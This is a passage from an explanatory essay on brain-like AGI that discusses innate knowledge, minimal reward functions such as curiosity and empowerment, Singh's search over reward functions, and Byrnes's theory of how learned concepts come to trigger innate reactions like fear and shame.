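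A follow-up, *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024), compared more types of network with data from 35 chicks. Networks that learned from the order of images in time tended to succeed and fail at the same angles as the chicks, so the two may learn in similar ways. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (2024) also suggests that chicks learn to recognise objects from what they see. In three experiments, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. If chicks hatched with a general understanding of shape, line drawings might have been enough.

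The chick experiments are better evidence for the borrowing argument than the physics results, because the network and the animal learned from the same surroundings. But the chick has an innate drive to stay close to whatever it saw first, and it decides where to walk and look. The researchers had to replace the drive with labels and the chick's own movements with a programmed camera.

### Inheriting an ability to learn quickly

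An animal could also inherit a brain that can quickly learn something it can't yet do. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, tried to breed artificial networks with this property.

Every network in a generation practised a task briefly, and those that did best afterwards became parents. Their offspring received the parents' weights from before practice, with a little random noise added, so no network inherited what its parent had learned. The main task was to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing.

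After 4,000 generations, the newborn networks were no better at the task than networks without this ancestry, but they learned it in 148 passes through the data, while the others needed 1,597. A newborn's poor performance is therefore weak evidence that it has inherited nothing useful. Shuvaev and colleagues' photograph network, by contrast, started out better at its task but learned no faster.

Evolving the networks saved about 1,450 practice passes, but it took 40 million passes if each generation had 100 networks and each network practised for 100 passes. The researchers tested the gain in speed only on the task that the networks had evolved to learn, so the networks may not learn quickly in general.

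The journal eLife published the preprint alongside its reviews and calls the evidence incomplete. One reviewer doubted that a genome could carry an entire set of weights, and wanted a comparison that would show whether selection contributed to the results. Another thought the method was mostly a rediscovery. MAML, a technique published in 2017, already searches for starting weights from which a network can learn a task in a few steps. This overlap weakens the paper's claim to novelty but supports the borrowing argument, because engineers may be able to produce this kind of readiness to learn without copying anything from a genome.

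### Puzzles that assume core knowledge

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet assumed that solvers would have core knowledge of objects, goals, counting and simple geometry. He tried to make all other knowledge, including language and school learning, irrelevant.

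The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small interactive games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. By July the top score was about 30 per cent.

In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for an OpenAI model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in its context.

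These results support the borrowing argument but also complicate it. In March, models already pretrained on enormous amounts of human data could do almost nothing in these games. They may have lacked the core knowledge, or they may have had it but been unable to use it while exploring an unfamiliar game. The harness with better context management added 37 points without teaching the model anything about objects or counting, which makes the second explanation more plausible. Companies may also have trained their newer models on similar games, and the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from that training rather than from pretraining. Still, GPT-6 Astra got this far without anyone first working out how the brain stores core knowledge.

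### What the recordings leave out

The second premise is weakest for bodily skill. A video of someone picking up an egg doesn't show how hard their fingers press, and a written description helps even less. Su and colleagues suspect that records of movement would help networks learn physics too, and they point to a newer set of children's videos that includes accelerometer readings.

Existing recordings of people don't contain everything a robot needs to control its body, but engineers can look for the rest outside the genome. They can record people steering the robot through a task, or let it practise in simulation. Copying an animal's innate reflexes wouldn't help the robot much, because they suit the animal's own body, as a foal's reflexes suit its muscles and weight.

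Inductive biases are harder to find in a recording. Zador illustrates the problem with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 to come next, but the rule

*f(n) = 2n + (4/3)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)*

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 42. The four numbers fit both rules equally well, so the preference for 10 has to come from the solver. A language model that has read many such puzzles will probably answer 10 as well, which means that training can supply some biases. But the model already needed a bias of some kind to generalise from the old puzzles to the new one.

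Engineers provide that first bias when they design a network, and a good choice can improve its performance. Pandey and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on the chick images, and these networks beat the two kinds of transformer by 7.3 and 19.6 per cent. The researchers think this may be because convolutional networks have a built-in preference for patterns among neighbouring pixels, but they haven't tested that explanation.

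A pretrained language model knows far more than any newborn. If innate knowledge were the main reason people learn from so little data, the model should learn almost anything new from a few examples. It often can when the examples are in its prompt, but training that changes its weights needs far more examples.

Patel quantified the contrast using Meta's language model Llama 3. Its 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, were trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.07 bits of storage per token. When the model reads a prompt, it uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, roughly 35 million times as much. That ratio overstates the difference in learning. Llama 3 chooses among about 128,000 possible tokens, so identifying one takes only 17 bits, and most of the 320 kilobytes can't be new information. But Karpathy agreed with the general point. He describes what a model retains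 from training as a hazy recollection, and compares the prompt to working memory.

Pretraining has given models plenty of knowledge, but they still learn less efficiently than people do. This is a reason to doubt that innate knowledge explains much of why people learn so efficiently. The brain's learning algorithm or its training signals may explain it instead.

### Could a brain-like learner import the knowledge?

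Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to start out knowing nothing about the world or itself, and engineers probably couldn't copy a language model's weights into it. Each weight applies to a connection between two particular units, so it is useless in a network that has different units or connects them differently.

Engineers would have other ways to transfer the knowledge. One established method is distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce the outputs of an older one, even if their designs are quite different. The brain-like system could also consult a language model whenever it needed a fact, as people do, although it would have to know enough to ask a sensible question and understand the answer.

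The simplest option may be to train the new system on the same books and videos. It would then store the knowledge in whatever form suits its own algorithm. If it learned as efficiently as a person, it would also need only a small fraction of the data that language models use. So the fourth premise doesn't depend on copying weights, because the human data would still be available even if nothing inside a language model were reusable.

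But a system that chooses its own actions also chooses much of what it learns from. Garrido and colleagues chose the clips V-JEPA watched, and engineers could choose a brain-like learner's data for a while too. Once the learner began to act for itself, it would need a reason to open a book. Byrnes thinks an early learner would need an innate curiosity drive, and possibly another drive that directs its attention to people, language or technology. With curiosity alone, it might study the shapes of clouds forever. He expects engineers could probably turn off the curiosity drive later, because by then the system would have learned that finding things out helps it get what it wants.

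## Can a short reward function train a general intelligence?

A programmer can write a curiosity drive in a few lines of code, and Byrnes thinks the rest of a minimal reward function may not be much longer. Marblestone suspects that people learn so much from so little experience because evolution gave them a large and varied set of training signals. If he is right, a learner with only a few of those signals might still become intelligent, but it would need far more experience than a person gets.

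### One reward in a complicated world

AlphaZero received a reward only when a game ended, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Go researchers had previously treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) points out that AlphaZero learned all of these skills by pursuing wins. It found new openings and learned to play safe when ahead. The same method produced a different set of skills in chess.

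"Reward Is Enough" suggests that general intelligence might arise from maximizing a single simple reward. A squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger still has to tell good nuts from bad ones, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the hiding places. Nobody has to reward these abilities separately, because a hungry squirrel in a forest needs all of them. In another example, a learner earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually set up a company. The paper therefore argues that many different rewards could lead to intelligence if the learner's surroundings are complex enough.

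TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called this claim so vague that it was almost meaningless, and complained that the paper kept repeating it instead of offering specific evidence. The complaint is partly fair, because someone who can choose the reward afterwards can describe any behaviour as maximising it, as Silver and colleagues accept. Their stronger claim is that ordinary rewards would produce intelligence even if nobody had chosen them for that purpose. But their evidence comes from board games, Atari games and robots that pick things up, which they admit are far narrower than the natural world.

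*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes a different part of the claim. Silver and colleagues prefer a reward that is a single number, and the reply argues against preferring this to methods that keep several objectives separate. That matters for how engineers should handle trade-offs, but it doesn't tell us how long a reward function has to be, because a function with hundreds of terms can still output a single number.

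The more serious gap is that Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about sample efficiency. A pebble collector would pick up a few pebbles by accident and learn from that, but it might take thousands of years to learn to found a company. They reply that a good learner can also learn by predicting what it will see and by watching others. That is reasonable, but then much of the learning would depend on something besides the reward.

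### Answers that a computer can check

AI companies now train language models with rewards almost as simple as AlphaZero's. As Patel described it to Marblestone, a model tries to solve a maths problem or write a program, and if the answer is right or the program passes its tests, training makes every token in that attempt more likely. Marblestone called this a conceptually "really dumb form of RL" (reinforcement learning). It lacks the value functions of the programs that learned Atari games a decade earlier, and he found it rather crazy that it works.

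Its success is good evidence that a very simple reward can add a lot of skill. But these models are pretrained, so they already know some mathematics and can write programs. Karpathy's early web agent also had a reward function, but it made almost no progress because it rarely received any reward.

Even a pretrained model can have this problem. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) studies agents that search for information and then answer a question. An agent makes five attempts at each question, and each answer gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the correct one. Training compares each score with the average of the five, so if all five are 0, the agent learns nothing from them. In one sample of 3,840 attempts from short training runs, 44 per cent scored the same as their group's average and so gave the agent nothing to learn from.

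The remedy was to add a bonus of up to 0.25 for progress in finding useful documents. Suppose two attempts both end in a wrong answer, but the first scores 0.8 for progress and the second scores 0.2. They now earn rewards of 0.2 and 0.05, so the agent can learn that the first search was better. The bonus is small enough that a fully correct answer always earns more than a completely wrong one.

This supports both sides a little. Rewarding only the final result left many attempts useless, as Marblestone might expect, but the researchers needed only one extra term to make some use of them.

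Language models learn from two short training signals, the error in predicting the next word and a reward for answers that pass a check. If this training led to general intelligence, it would show that long training signals aren't necessary. But people wrote most of the text that the models learn to predict, and their own drives influenced what they wrote. The result would therefore be weaker evidence about a brain-like learner that starts with no knowledge and has to find its own experience.

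### Rewarding surprise

A learner with no knowledge needs some reason to explore before it has earned any other reward. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives it one by rewarding it for surprise. At each step the learner uses its present situation and its chosen action to predict what will happen next. In its simplest form, the curiosity reward is

*r = ‖predicted next situation − actual next situation‖²*,

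which is large when the prediction is badly wrong. The same error has two jobs. It is a loss for the part of the system that makes predictions, which learns to reduce it, and a reward for the part that chooses actions, which learns to look for more of it.

Suppose a robot opens a cupboard for the first time and its prediction error is 8. The next three times, the error is 4, 2 and 1. Opening the cupboard now earns little reward, so the robot looks for something else it can't yet predict.

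A reward for curiosity can teach a system a surprising amount. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) trained agents with no other reward, and they learned to play many Atari games and got through more than 11 levels of Mario. When agents trained this way controlled both sides of a game of Pong, they learned to keep long rallies going. According to the study, curiosity matches the score fairly well because game designers arrange their levels so that players keep meeting new things as they make progress. Seeking out new things leads to progress less reliably in the real world.

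A television showing random pictures is a trap for this kind of learner. If the error is 8 every time the picture changes, the television never becomes boring, and the robot may never go back to the cupboards. The 2018 study tested this by putting a television in a maze and giving the agents an action that changed the channel. The agents learned much more slowly, though after a very long time some consistently reached the maze's goal.

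Researchers have known about this problem since 1991, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes several attempts to solve it. The first was to reward a fall in the error instead of the error itself. The robot would then receive 4, 2 and 1 for returning to the cupboard, because its predictions improved by those amounts, and an average of zero for watching television. However, it is hard to estimate how much a learner is about to improve. The 2017 method has the system concentrate on things that its own actions affect, so it can ignore leaves blowing in the wind. That method fails when the agent has a remote control, because its actions then affect the random pictures.

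Curiosity therefore looks like a good example of a short reward that is hard to get right. The fixes don't need much code, but a programmer might not notice the flaw in the obvious version until a learner got stuck watching a television.

### Keeping options open

Jacob Cannell, who has debated human drives with Byrnes online, would add a drive for empowerment. An agent is empowered when its actions can lead to many different futures. In a world without chance, a simple measure is

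*empowerment = log₂(number of different situations the agent can reach in n steps)*.

A cat that can reach 16 places in the next few seconds has an empowerment of 4 bits. If a dog pins it to the floor, the cat can reach only one place, and its empowerment drops to 0. Cannell watched his own young cat and dog play this way. He thinks the cat learned to run because being stuck is bad in itself, so it didn't need a separate innate drive for every way of getting stuck.

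Cannell explains a lot of human behaviour in the same way. Babies learn to control their limbs because this gives them more options. Then they discover that their parents' beliefs also affect what they can do, so they learn to influence those beliefs, and Cannell thinks an interest in social status follows. He doubts that evolution could have written a separate reward into the brainstem for each of the enormous number of things people can learn. If he is right, curiosity and empowerment might account for much of what people want.

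Byrnes thinks a general measure of options can't do that much. Carrying a lock pick may give you more options in a city but not on a remote mountain, so you can't judge its value without some idea of where you will be later. A baby has even less information for judging what will be useful. Newborn bats flap their arms constantly, although at first this is no more useful to them than it would be to a human baby. Byrnes would say that bats flap and human babies don't because they have different innate drives for particular movements, such as grasping and standing up.

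Cannell replies that empowerment is always an estimate based on what the learner already knows, so it doesn't require a baby to know the future. He thinks bats flap while babies flail mainly because their arms are different. He also points out that people are slow to learn to walk, which would be odd if evolution had given them strong innate help with it.

Play is harder for Cannell to explain. Rats still play with each other after losing their cortex, so play probably doesn't depend on the cortex working out which actions will keep the rats' options open. Byrnes also notes that laughter is an innate expression that accompanies fun. This is fairly good evidence that play has its own drive. Byrnes argues that genes also affect how much people care about status, while Cannell replies that the genes may only change the balance between curiosity and the desire for control. Heritability alone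 can't show which explanation is right.

The two men disagree about what evolution put into the human reward function, but neither thinks a machine needs a long reward function to become capable. Even if Byrnes is right about play and grasping, engineers may be able to leave them out of a machine's reward function.

### What Byrnes would put in and leave out

Byrnes puts the drives that general intelligence requires in Category A, the other human drives in Category B, and drives that engineers might invent, such as one for making better solar cells, in Category C. A minimal reward function would need Category A and perhaps something from Category C to give the system a useful job.

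He suggests that, besides the drives for curiosity and for attention to people, language or technology, Category A may include signals that help set up the learning subsystem, for example by sending errors and rewards to particular parts of it.

Byrnes thinks the two drives, curiosity and a drive to listen to speech, wouldn't be very difficult to build. Researchers have written a lot about curiosity, and the speech drive needs little more than a program that can tell speech from other sounds. Such programs already exist, and an imperfect one would do. The human brainstem seems to do something similar when it directs a person's attention to faces.

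Byrnes puts social instincts in Category B, along with hunger, disgust, awe and the fear of spiders. His main argument is that people's social instincts vary a lot, yet even people with unusual ones have general intelligence. Some people with sociopathic traits seem to lack much of the usual sympathy or guilt, but they can still understand science and make and carry out elaborate plans. His other examples are autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala (a part of the brain involved in fear) and feels few negative social emotions. He even doubts that typical social instincts help with general intelligence.

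This is a strong argument against the idea that intelligence needs one particular set of social feelings, but weaker evidence that a learner could do without social drives altogether. Byrnes thinks these people have much the same innate circuits as everyone else, with some drives stronger or weaker. He says even sociopaths seem more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys, and an interest in people may be why a child learns a language. These people also usually grew up around parents and teachers with more typical social instincts, who had their own reasons to teach them.

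Byrnes also argues from anatomy that flexible, intelligent behaviour needs a greatly enlarged learning subsystem. The telencephalon, which consists mostly of the cortex and striatum, makes up 87 per cent of the human brain by volume, compared with 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 51 per cent in chickens and 22 per cent in frogs. His conclusion seems right, but a large learning subsystem might still need many signals to learn quickly, so the percentages don't show that the reward function can be short.

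Although Byrnes is confident in simple rewards, he says he doesn't really know what belongs in Category A. He thinks a competent researcher might find a suitable set of drives in a couple of tries, or it might be extremely hard. He is also vague about the signals that set up the learning subsystem, and Marblestone expects to find most of the complexity in those signals.

### Why many signals might teach faster

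Marblestone calls his view a "personal hunch", and he compares the brain's many loss functions to a curriculum.

A learner can learn more from the same experience if it predicts more things. A chess player who learns only from results gets less than two bits from a whole game, because there are only three possible results. A child walking through a garden can learn from her errors in predicting what she will see, where her foot will land, whether she is about to flinch and whether the person beside her is about to laugh. If separate parts of her brain learn from each of these errors, an hour in the garden could teach her a lot even if nothing rewarding happens.

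But an engineer could get much of this benefit from one short rule, "predict everything." Marblestone himself says the cortex may be a very general prediction engine. A language model predicts the next token from the ones before it, but he thinks any area of the cortex might predict any part of its input from any other part. A system like that could learn to guess a sound from a picture, or a picture from a sound, without a separate loss function for each. His hunch matters to engineers only if the brain learns something important from its more specific signals that a general predictor would miss or learn too slowly.

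The most likely candidates are predictions about the body and about other people. Marblestone thinks some areas learn to predict what the steering subsystem will do next, for example whether it will trigger a flinch or a laugh. Flies have a simple version of this. In the mushroom body, a learning centre in the fly's brain, particular dopamine signals train particular groups of neurons to connect smells and other sensations with food or harm. This shows that evolution has produced separate training signals, at least in flies, but not how much slower a fly would learn with a single signal.

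Marblestone also gives reward a large role in his account of human evolution. He thinks a mouse's cortex is quite similar to a person's, so the potential for much of what people do may have existed long before there were people. A few genetic changes could have enlarged the cortex and connected it to new social instincts. Children could then learn from their elders how to make a spear instead of working it out for themselves. Patel objected that as brains get larger, primates gain more neurons than rodents do, which may mean that the cortex itself improved. Marblestone accepted this was possible.

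Social learning would let people learn from far fewer examples, because one sentence from an expert can replace years of trial and error. But Byrnes's list already includes a drive to pay attention to people and language. If that drive is enough to make a learner watch and listen, engineers may not need the shame, pride and affection that go with human social learning.

Marblestone also acknowledges other explanations for why people learn so efficiently. The brain may use a better learning algorithm or represent its input in a more useful form. Some researchers are trying to build vision systems that need less training because their architecture already assumes that surfaces enclose objects and that near objects hide far ones. Such built-in assumptions, called inductive biases, could reduce the experience a system needs without adding anything to its reward function. Marblestone says these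 possibilities are hard to tell apart while nobody knows what learning algorithm the brain runs.

### Searching through 54,000 reward functions

Before he co-wrote *Reward is enough*, Satinder Singh helped test whether evolution should reward anything besides reproductive success. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes an artificial world small enough that they could try tens of thousands of reward functions in it.

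The world was a grid of 36 squares with some walls and two boxes, each in a different corner, so there were six possible layouts. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat during that step or the food escaped. An open box had a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step. Each time the agent ate, its fitness rose by one and it stopped being hungry for one step.

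Singh and colleagues kept the agent's fitness separate from its reward. They wanted the reward function *r* that maximised

*average over layouts and lifetimes of F(the lifetime of an agent that learns from r)*,

where *F* is the number of meals. Each candidate gave a value between −1 and 1 to seven combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes. The agent learned from that reward by temporal-difference learning, and the researchers counted how much it ate. They tried about 54,000 functions.

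In one version of the experiment, the boxes contained food throughout the agent's lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps but there was no food in the first half, a kind of childhood. The table shows the best reward functions overall and the best ones that rewarded only eating.

| Situation | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: best reward for eating only | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best reward for eating only |
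|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one closed, one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

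The best reward functions gave the agent a higher reward for opening a box, even when it didn't eat. When food was always available, the agent earned 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box. In the version with a childhood, opening a box reduced the penalty from 0.05 to 0.01. The smaller penalty was enough to make the agent play with the boxes before they contained any food, so it already knew where they were and how to open them when the food arrived.

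The agent also learned to run back and forth between the boxes. An open box took ten steps on average to close, and the trip to the other box was usually shorter, so the agent ate more by visiting both. An agent rewarded only for eating tended to wait beside one box. But the reward for opening boxes had to be small, because some reward functions made the agent open boxes even more often and neglect to eat.

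A second experiment produced a bigger difference. The agent had to find a worm at the end of one of three corridors, but it couldn't see the worm until it reached it. After each meal, a new worm appeared in a different corridor. The agent planned as if it could see everything that mattered, so it expected food where it had found food before. Besides eating, Singh and colleagues let the reward depend on

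*1 − 1/c*,

where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last did the same thing in the same place. Repeating an action immediately earns 0 from this term, and returning to it after 100 steps earns 0.99. The best reward function gave this term almost seven times as much weight as eating. Agents with that function ate about 409 worms in a lifetime. Agents that moved at random ate about 61, and agents that got their reward only from eating ate about one, because most of them got stuck.

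The search included rewards for eating only, so the best reward function it found could not have done worse than the best of those. The experiments show how large the advantage can be and where it comes from. The extra rewards made up for the agents' short lives and poor learning. Singh and colleagues say that rewarding fitness directly would have been enough in a stable world if the agents had lived long enough and had a learning algorithm sure to find the best behaviour.

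This is the most useful evidence here for deciding between Marblestone and Byrnes, because it suggests that the right reward function depends on the learner. Animals live short lives, so Marblestone has good reason to expect that evolution rewarded many things that help them learn. An engineer with a better learning algorithm, or one who can run a simulation for as long as she likes, may need fewer such rewards. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to have a very good learning algorithm, but an AGI that copies the brain's algorithm may also copy the weaknesses that evolution's extra rewards made up for.

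The experiments don't show that good reward functions are short, because Singh and colleagues considered only short ones, made of seven numbers in one experiment and two in the other. They also chose what the functions could refer to, and included a term for actions not taken recently because they expected exploration to help.

The box experiment's grid is also very different from the world a child grows up in. The agents learned a separate value for every action in every situation, so nothing they learned in one corner carried over to another. A learner that generalises well might need less reward for opening boxes, but it might need more in the real world, which contains far more things it could waste its time on.

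Even in this tiny world, the search took 10.8 million lifetimes for each version of the experiment, because the researchers tested 54,000 reward functions and averaged each one's results over 200 sampled worlds. Nobody could test rewards that way on a learner that needed years to grow up.

The results also show that a reward can contain knowledge. A standard textbook on reinforcement learning advises programmers to use reward to specify what a robot should achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues agree that this is sensible for someone who writes rewards by hand. But a reward for opening boxes encodes the fact that food comes from boxes. Evolution may have put some of its knowledge into people's drives in the same way. If so, an engineer who borrows knowledge from human data may be able to leave some of those drives out.

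### Thirty hours of driving lessons

Byrnes often uses driving to show how efficiently people learn. The human brain evolved long before there were cars, but a person can learn to drive with a little instruction and about 30 hours of practice. He contrasts this with self-driving cars, which took dozens of experts, 15 years and 5 billion dollars.

Readers of the comparison objected that it leaves out most of what the person learned beforehand. A 17-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has about 99,000 hours of experience, so 30 hours of lessons add only 0.03 per cent. She has spent years judging distances, moving around obstacles and guessing what other people are about to do, and she has probably watched her parents drive.

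The roads help her too. People have spent more than a century adapting lanes, signs, pedals and traffic rules to human eyes and hands, and many died in the process. Early drivers often did things that would make an AI company redesign its car if the software did them once. One reader pointed out that a new immigrant who speaks no English can't pass Britain's theory test without learning English or Welsh, and the immigrant's reward function isn't the reason.

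The two totals also measure different things, since the 5 billion dollars covers designing the learner as well as teaching it, while the 30 hours leave out everything evolution did. And a company can copy one trained car's software into thousands of others, whereas every teenager has to take lessons.

Even after these corrections, 99,000 hours is fairly little experience for everything a teenager can do, so people probably do learn efficiently. But we can't learn much about why from the example of driving. Marblestone could say that fear makes a teenage driver careful, that she wants her instructor's approval, and that years of innate interest in people taught her to predict pedestrians. Byrnes could reply that nobody is born wanting to stay in lane, and that a good enough learning algorithm could learn the same things from a much simpler reward.

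A fairer test would give two artificial learners the same algorithm and the same years of varied experience, but one would have only a few simple drives and the other a much larger set. If both needed about the same number of lessons to learn to drive, Marblestone's extra signals would look unnecessary for this kind of learning. If the learner with fewer drives needed thousands of hours of practice, Byrnes's list for Category A would be too short.

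## How can innate signals reward things the genome cannot name?

A teenager's wish for her driving instructor's approval is hard to trace to her genes. Human brains evolved long before driving instructors existed, so she had to learn the concept, and nobody could have predicted which of her neurons would represent it. If the wish for approval is innate, something must connect those neurons to a signal that makes approval feel good.

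Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in 2025 that he found this mysterious. A desire for food that smells good is easy to explain, because a smell is a chemical. Genes can build a sensor for it and connect the sensor to dopamine neurons. But people have no sensor for their standing in society, so the brain has to work it out from many pieces of information. Sutskever felt sure that social desires are innate, but he couldn't see how genes make anyone care about the result.

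Sutskever's puzzle is one form of the symbol grounding problem. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave that name to the question of how symbols in a mind connect to the things they stand for. Here, learned concepts have to connect to innate reactions such as shame. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics stings because it implies that you are stupid. Genes can't wire the right neurons to the sting, because those neurons came to represent Rita and politics only through experience. If the brain learns the connection, its learning algorithm needs a signal that shows when it has the right answer, so an explanation must also identify where that signal comes from.

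### Why genes can't look up a concept

Sutskever suggested to Patel that genes might reward activity at the location where the brain usually tracks social standing, since most areas of the cortex are in roughly the same place in everyone. He then rejected the idea because some people lose half of their brain to surgery in childhood, and all the usual areas end up in the half that remains. Patel pointed out that in people born blind, other senses take over the visual areas, and he would be surprised if those people didn't want others to like them.

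Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, had already made a more general argument in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He compares the genome to engineers who want an AI to value trees. The AI will probably form a concept of trees as it learns, but the engineers can't write a program before training that will find this concept inside the network. Genes also have to lay down their circuits before the brain learns. Turner infers that genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts about death and responds with fear, or circuits that detect thoughts about family, cheating on a partner or someone of higher status.

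Turner accepts that genes can build detectors like the one that makes a mouse run from a looming shape. A similar circuit could release a reward at the sight of a cute face. But that circuit responds to a pattern of light, so it doesn't respond when a father at work thinks about his baby at home.

Turner also considers whether concepts might form in predictable positions relative to one another, so that a circuit could find "person" by starting from the shape detectors. Like Patel, he argues that people born blind have a very different cortical layout yet still care about others, so such a circuit can't be an important reason why people care. He first put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at under 4 per cent, raised it to 8 per cent after a conversation with another researcher, and later lowered it to 3 per cent.

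Those odds look too low, given the discussion under the essay. Several commenters argued that genes could use rough stand-ins for a concept. Turner replied that he couldn't think of a stand-in for "someone is cheating me" reliable enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats. Another commenter pointed out that animals had complicated circuits for regulating the body long before they had a cortex, and that evolution could have connected the cortex to those circuits. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this more, and that genes may have more access than he had supposed.

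His argument works well against a circuit that looks up a finished concept, but it doesn't rule out a circuit that trains another part of the brain to find the concept, which is what Byrnes proposes.

### How the word "spider" comes to trigger a flinch

Marblestone told Patel that Byrnes has essentially answered Sutskever's question, though he also called the theory "very speculative". He explained it with a spider.

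The process starts with a crude innate detector. When something small and dark moves quickly towards the body, the superior colliculus responds and the person flinches. The detector makes mistakes, since a centipede can set it off and a venomous spider that sits still may not.

A thought assessor then learns to predict the flinch. Byrnes thinks the brain has many of these predictors, mostly in the striatum and the amygdala, and that each predicts one particular thing the steering subsystem is about to do. The flinch assessor receives signals from many neurons in the cortex. Whenever a flinch happens, or a predicted flinch doesn't, the assessor adjusts the weight it gives to the neurons that were active just beforehand.

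A simple learning rule of this kind would be

*p = Σ wᵢxᵢ* and *Δwᵢ = ½(F − p)xᵢ*,

where *xᵢ* is 1 if concept *i* is active and 0 if it isn't, *wᵢ* is the weight on that concept, *p* is the prediction, and *F* is 1 if the person flinches and 0 if she doesn't. The table follows three events in one person's life, with all the weights starting at 0.

| Event | Prediction | Flinch | Weight on "spider" | Weight on "cellar" | Weight on "garden" |
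|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spider runs at her in the cellar | 0 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| She visits the cellar and sees no spider | 0.5 | No | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A spider runs at her in the garden | 0.5 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The assessor already gives most of the weight to the spider. It still gives a little to the cellar and the garden, but that weight will shrink each time she goes there and nothing happens.

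Now a friend tells her there is a spider on her back. The innate detector doesn't respond, because she can't see her back and the superior colliculus can't process English. But the sentence activates the spider concept in her cortex, which raises the assessor's prediction to 0.75, and that prediction alone can trigger the innate reaction.

Patel found this step puzzling, because the assessor had never been trained on that sentence. Marblestone answered that the generalisation comes from the cortex. The word and the animal activate some of the same learned neurons, so what the assessor learned from one carries over to the other. The reward function itself does not generalise this way. A penalty for flinching could teach her to avoid places where things run at her, but her shudder at a book about spiders comes from the assessor.

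A prediction that can trigger the reaction it predicts can keep confirming itself. The thought of a spider would produce a flinch, the flinch would confirm the assessor's prediction, and the fear would never fade. The steering subsystem therefore needs some way to overrule the assessor. Byrnes describes how this might work when a small child meets a stranger. An innate circuit makes the child afraid of the unfamiliar adult, and the assessor learns to expect fear. But the stranger stays and plays, nothing bad happens, and after a while other circuits in the brainstem end the fear. The assessor learns from that too, so the child is relaxed on the stranger's next visit.

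Daydreaming causes a different problem. If she is thinking about a beach when the spider appears, the rule above would put weight on the beach. Byrnes suggests that the innate detector also pulls her attention to the spider, and that this assessor learns only while she is paying attention to what she sees. He came to this part of the theory later, and offers several guesses about how the brain might turn the learning off.

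The innate part may be even simpler than Marblestone's version. According to one commenter on Turner's essay, recent work suggests that the visual system just prioritizes shapes like those of spiders and snakes, whereas researchers used to think the fear itself was hardwired. People would then be more likely to learn to fear a spider than a teacup. Something would still have to extend the fear from the shape to the word "spider".

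Byrnes applies the same idea to laughter in *A Theory of Laughter*. He thinks an innate circuit makes a young animal laugh when it detects slight signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as when someone tickles a baby. He calls this description of the circuit oversimplified. Marblestone says in *Asterisk* that researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. A laughter assessor would learn to predict when the circuit will respond, and as a person's concepts become more abstract, the assessor could respond to a joke that is slightly threatening or confusing.

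### From a frown to shame

Shame needs more steps because it depends on what someone else feels. Byrnes gives his fullest account in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026, preprint, version 3). Suppose a young scientist makes a mistake during a talk and sees a senior colleague frown at her.

Innate detectors in her brainstem respond to his face and gaze, and switch on a signal that roughly means "thinking of another person". An assessor learns to predict this signal too, so the signal can come on later when she is only remembering him.

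The signal then draws her attention away from her own body for a fraction of a second. The part of her cortex that usually represents her own feelings is cut off from them and instead represents whatever feeling fits her other thoughts, which are about her colleague. An assessor that learned to recognise displeasure from her own now responds to his. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is involuntary and much faster than what people usually mean by empathy, and it can lead to envy as easily as to sympathy.

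Her steering subsystem now has two signals, one for "person" and one for "displeasure". Together they can stand for "that person is displeased" without any reference to colleagues or talks. Byrnes suggests that a circuit turns this into a reward using two more quantities. If their effects simply multiplied, the rule would be

*r = a × f × p*,

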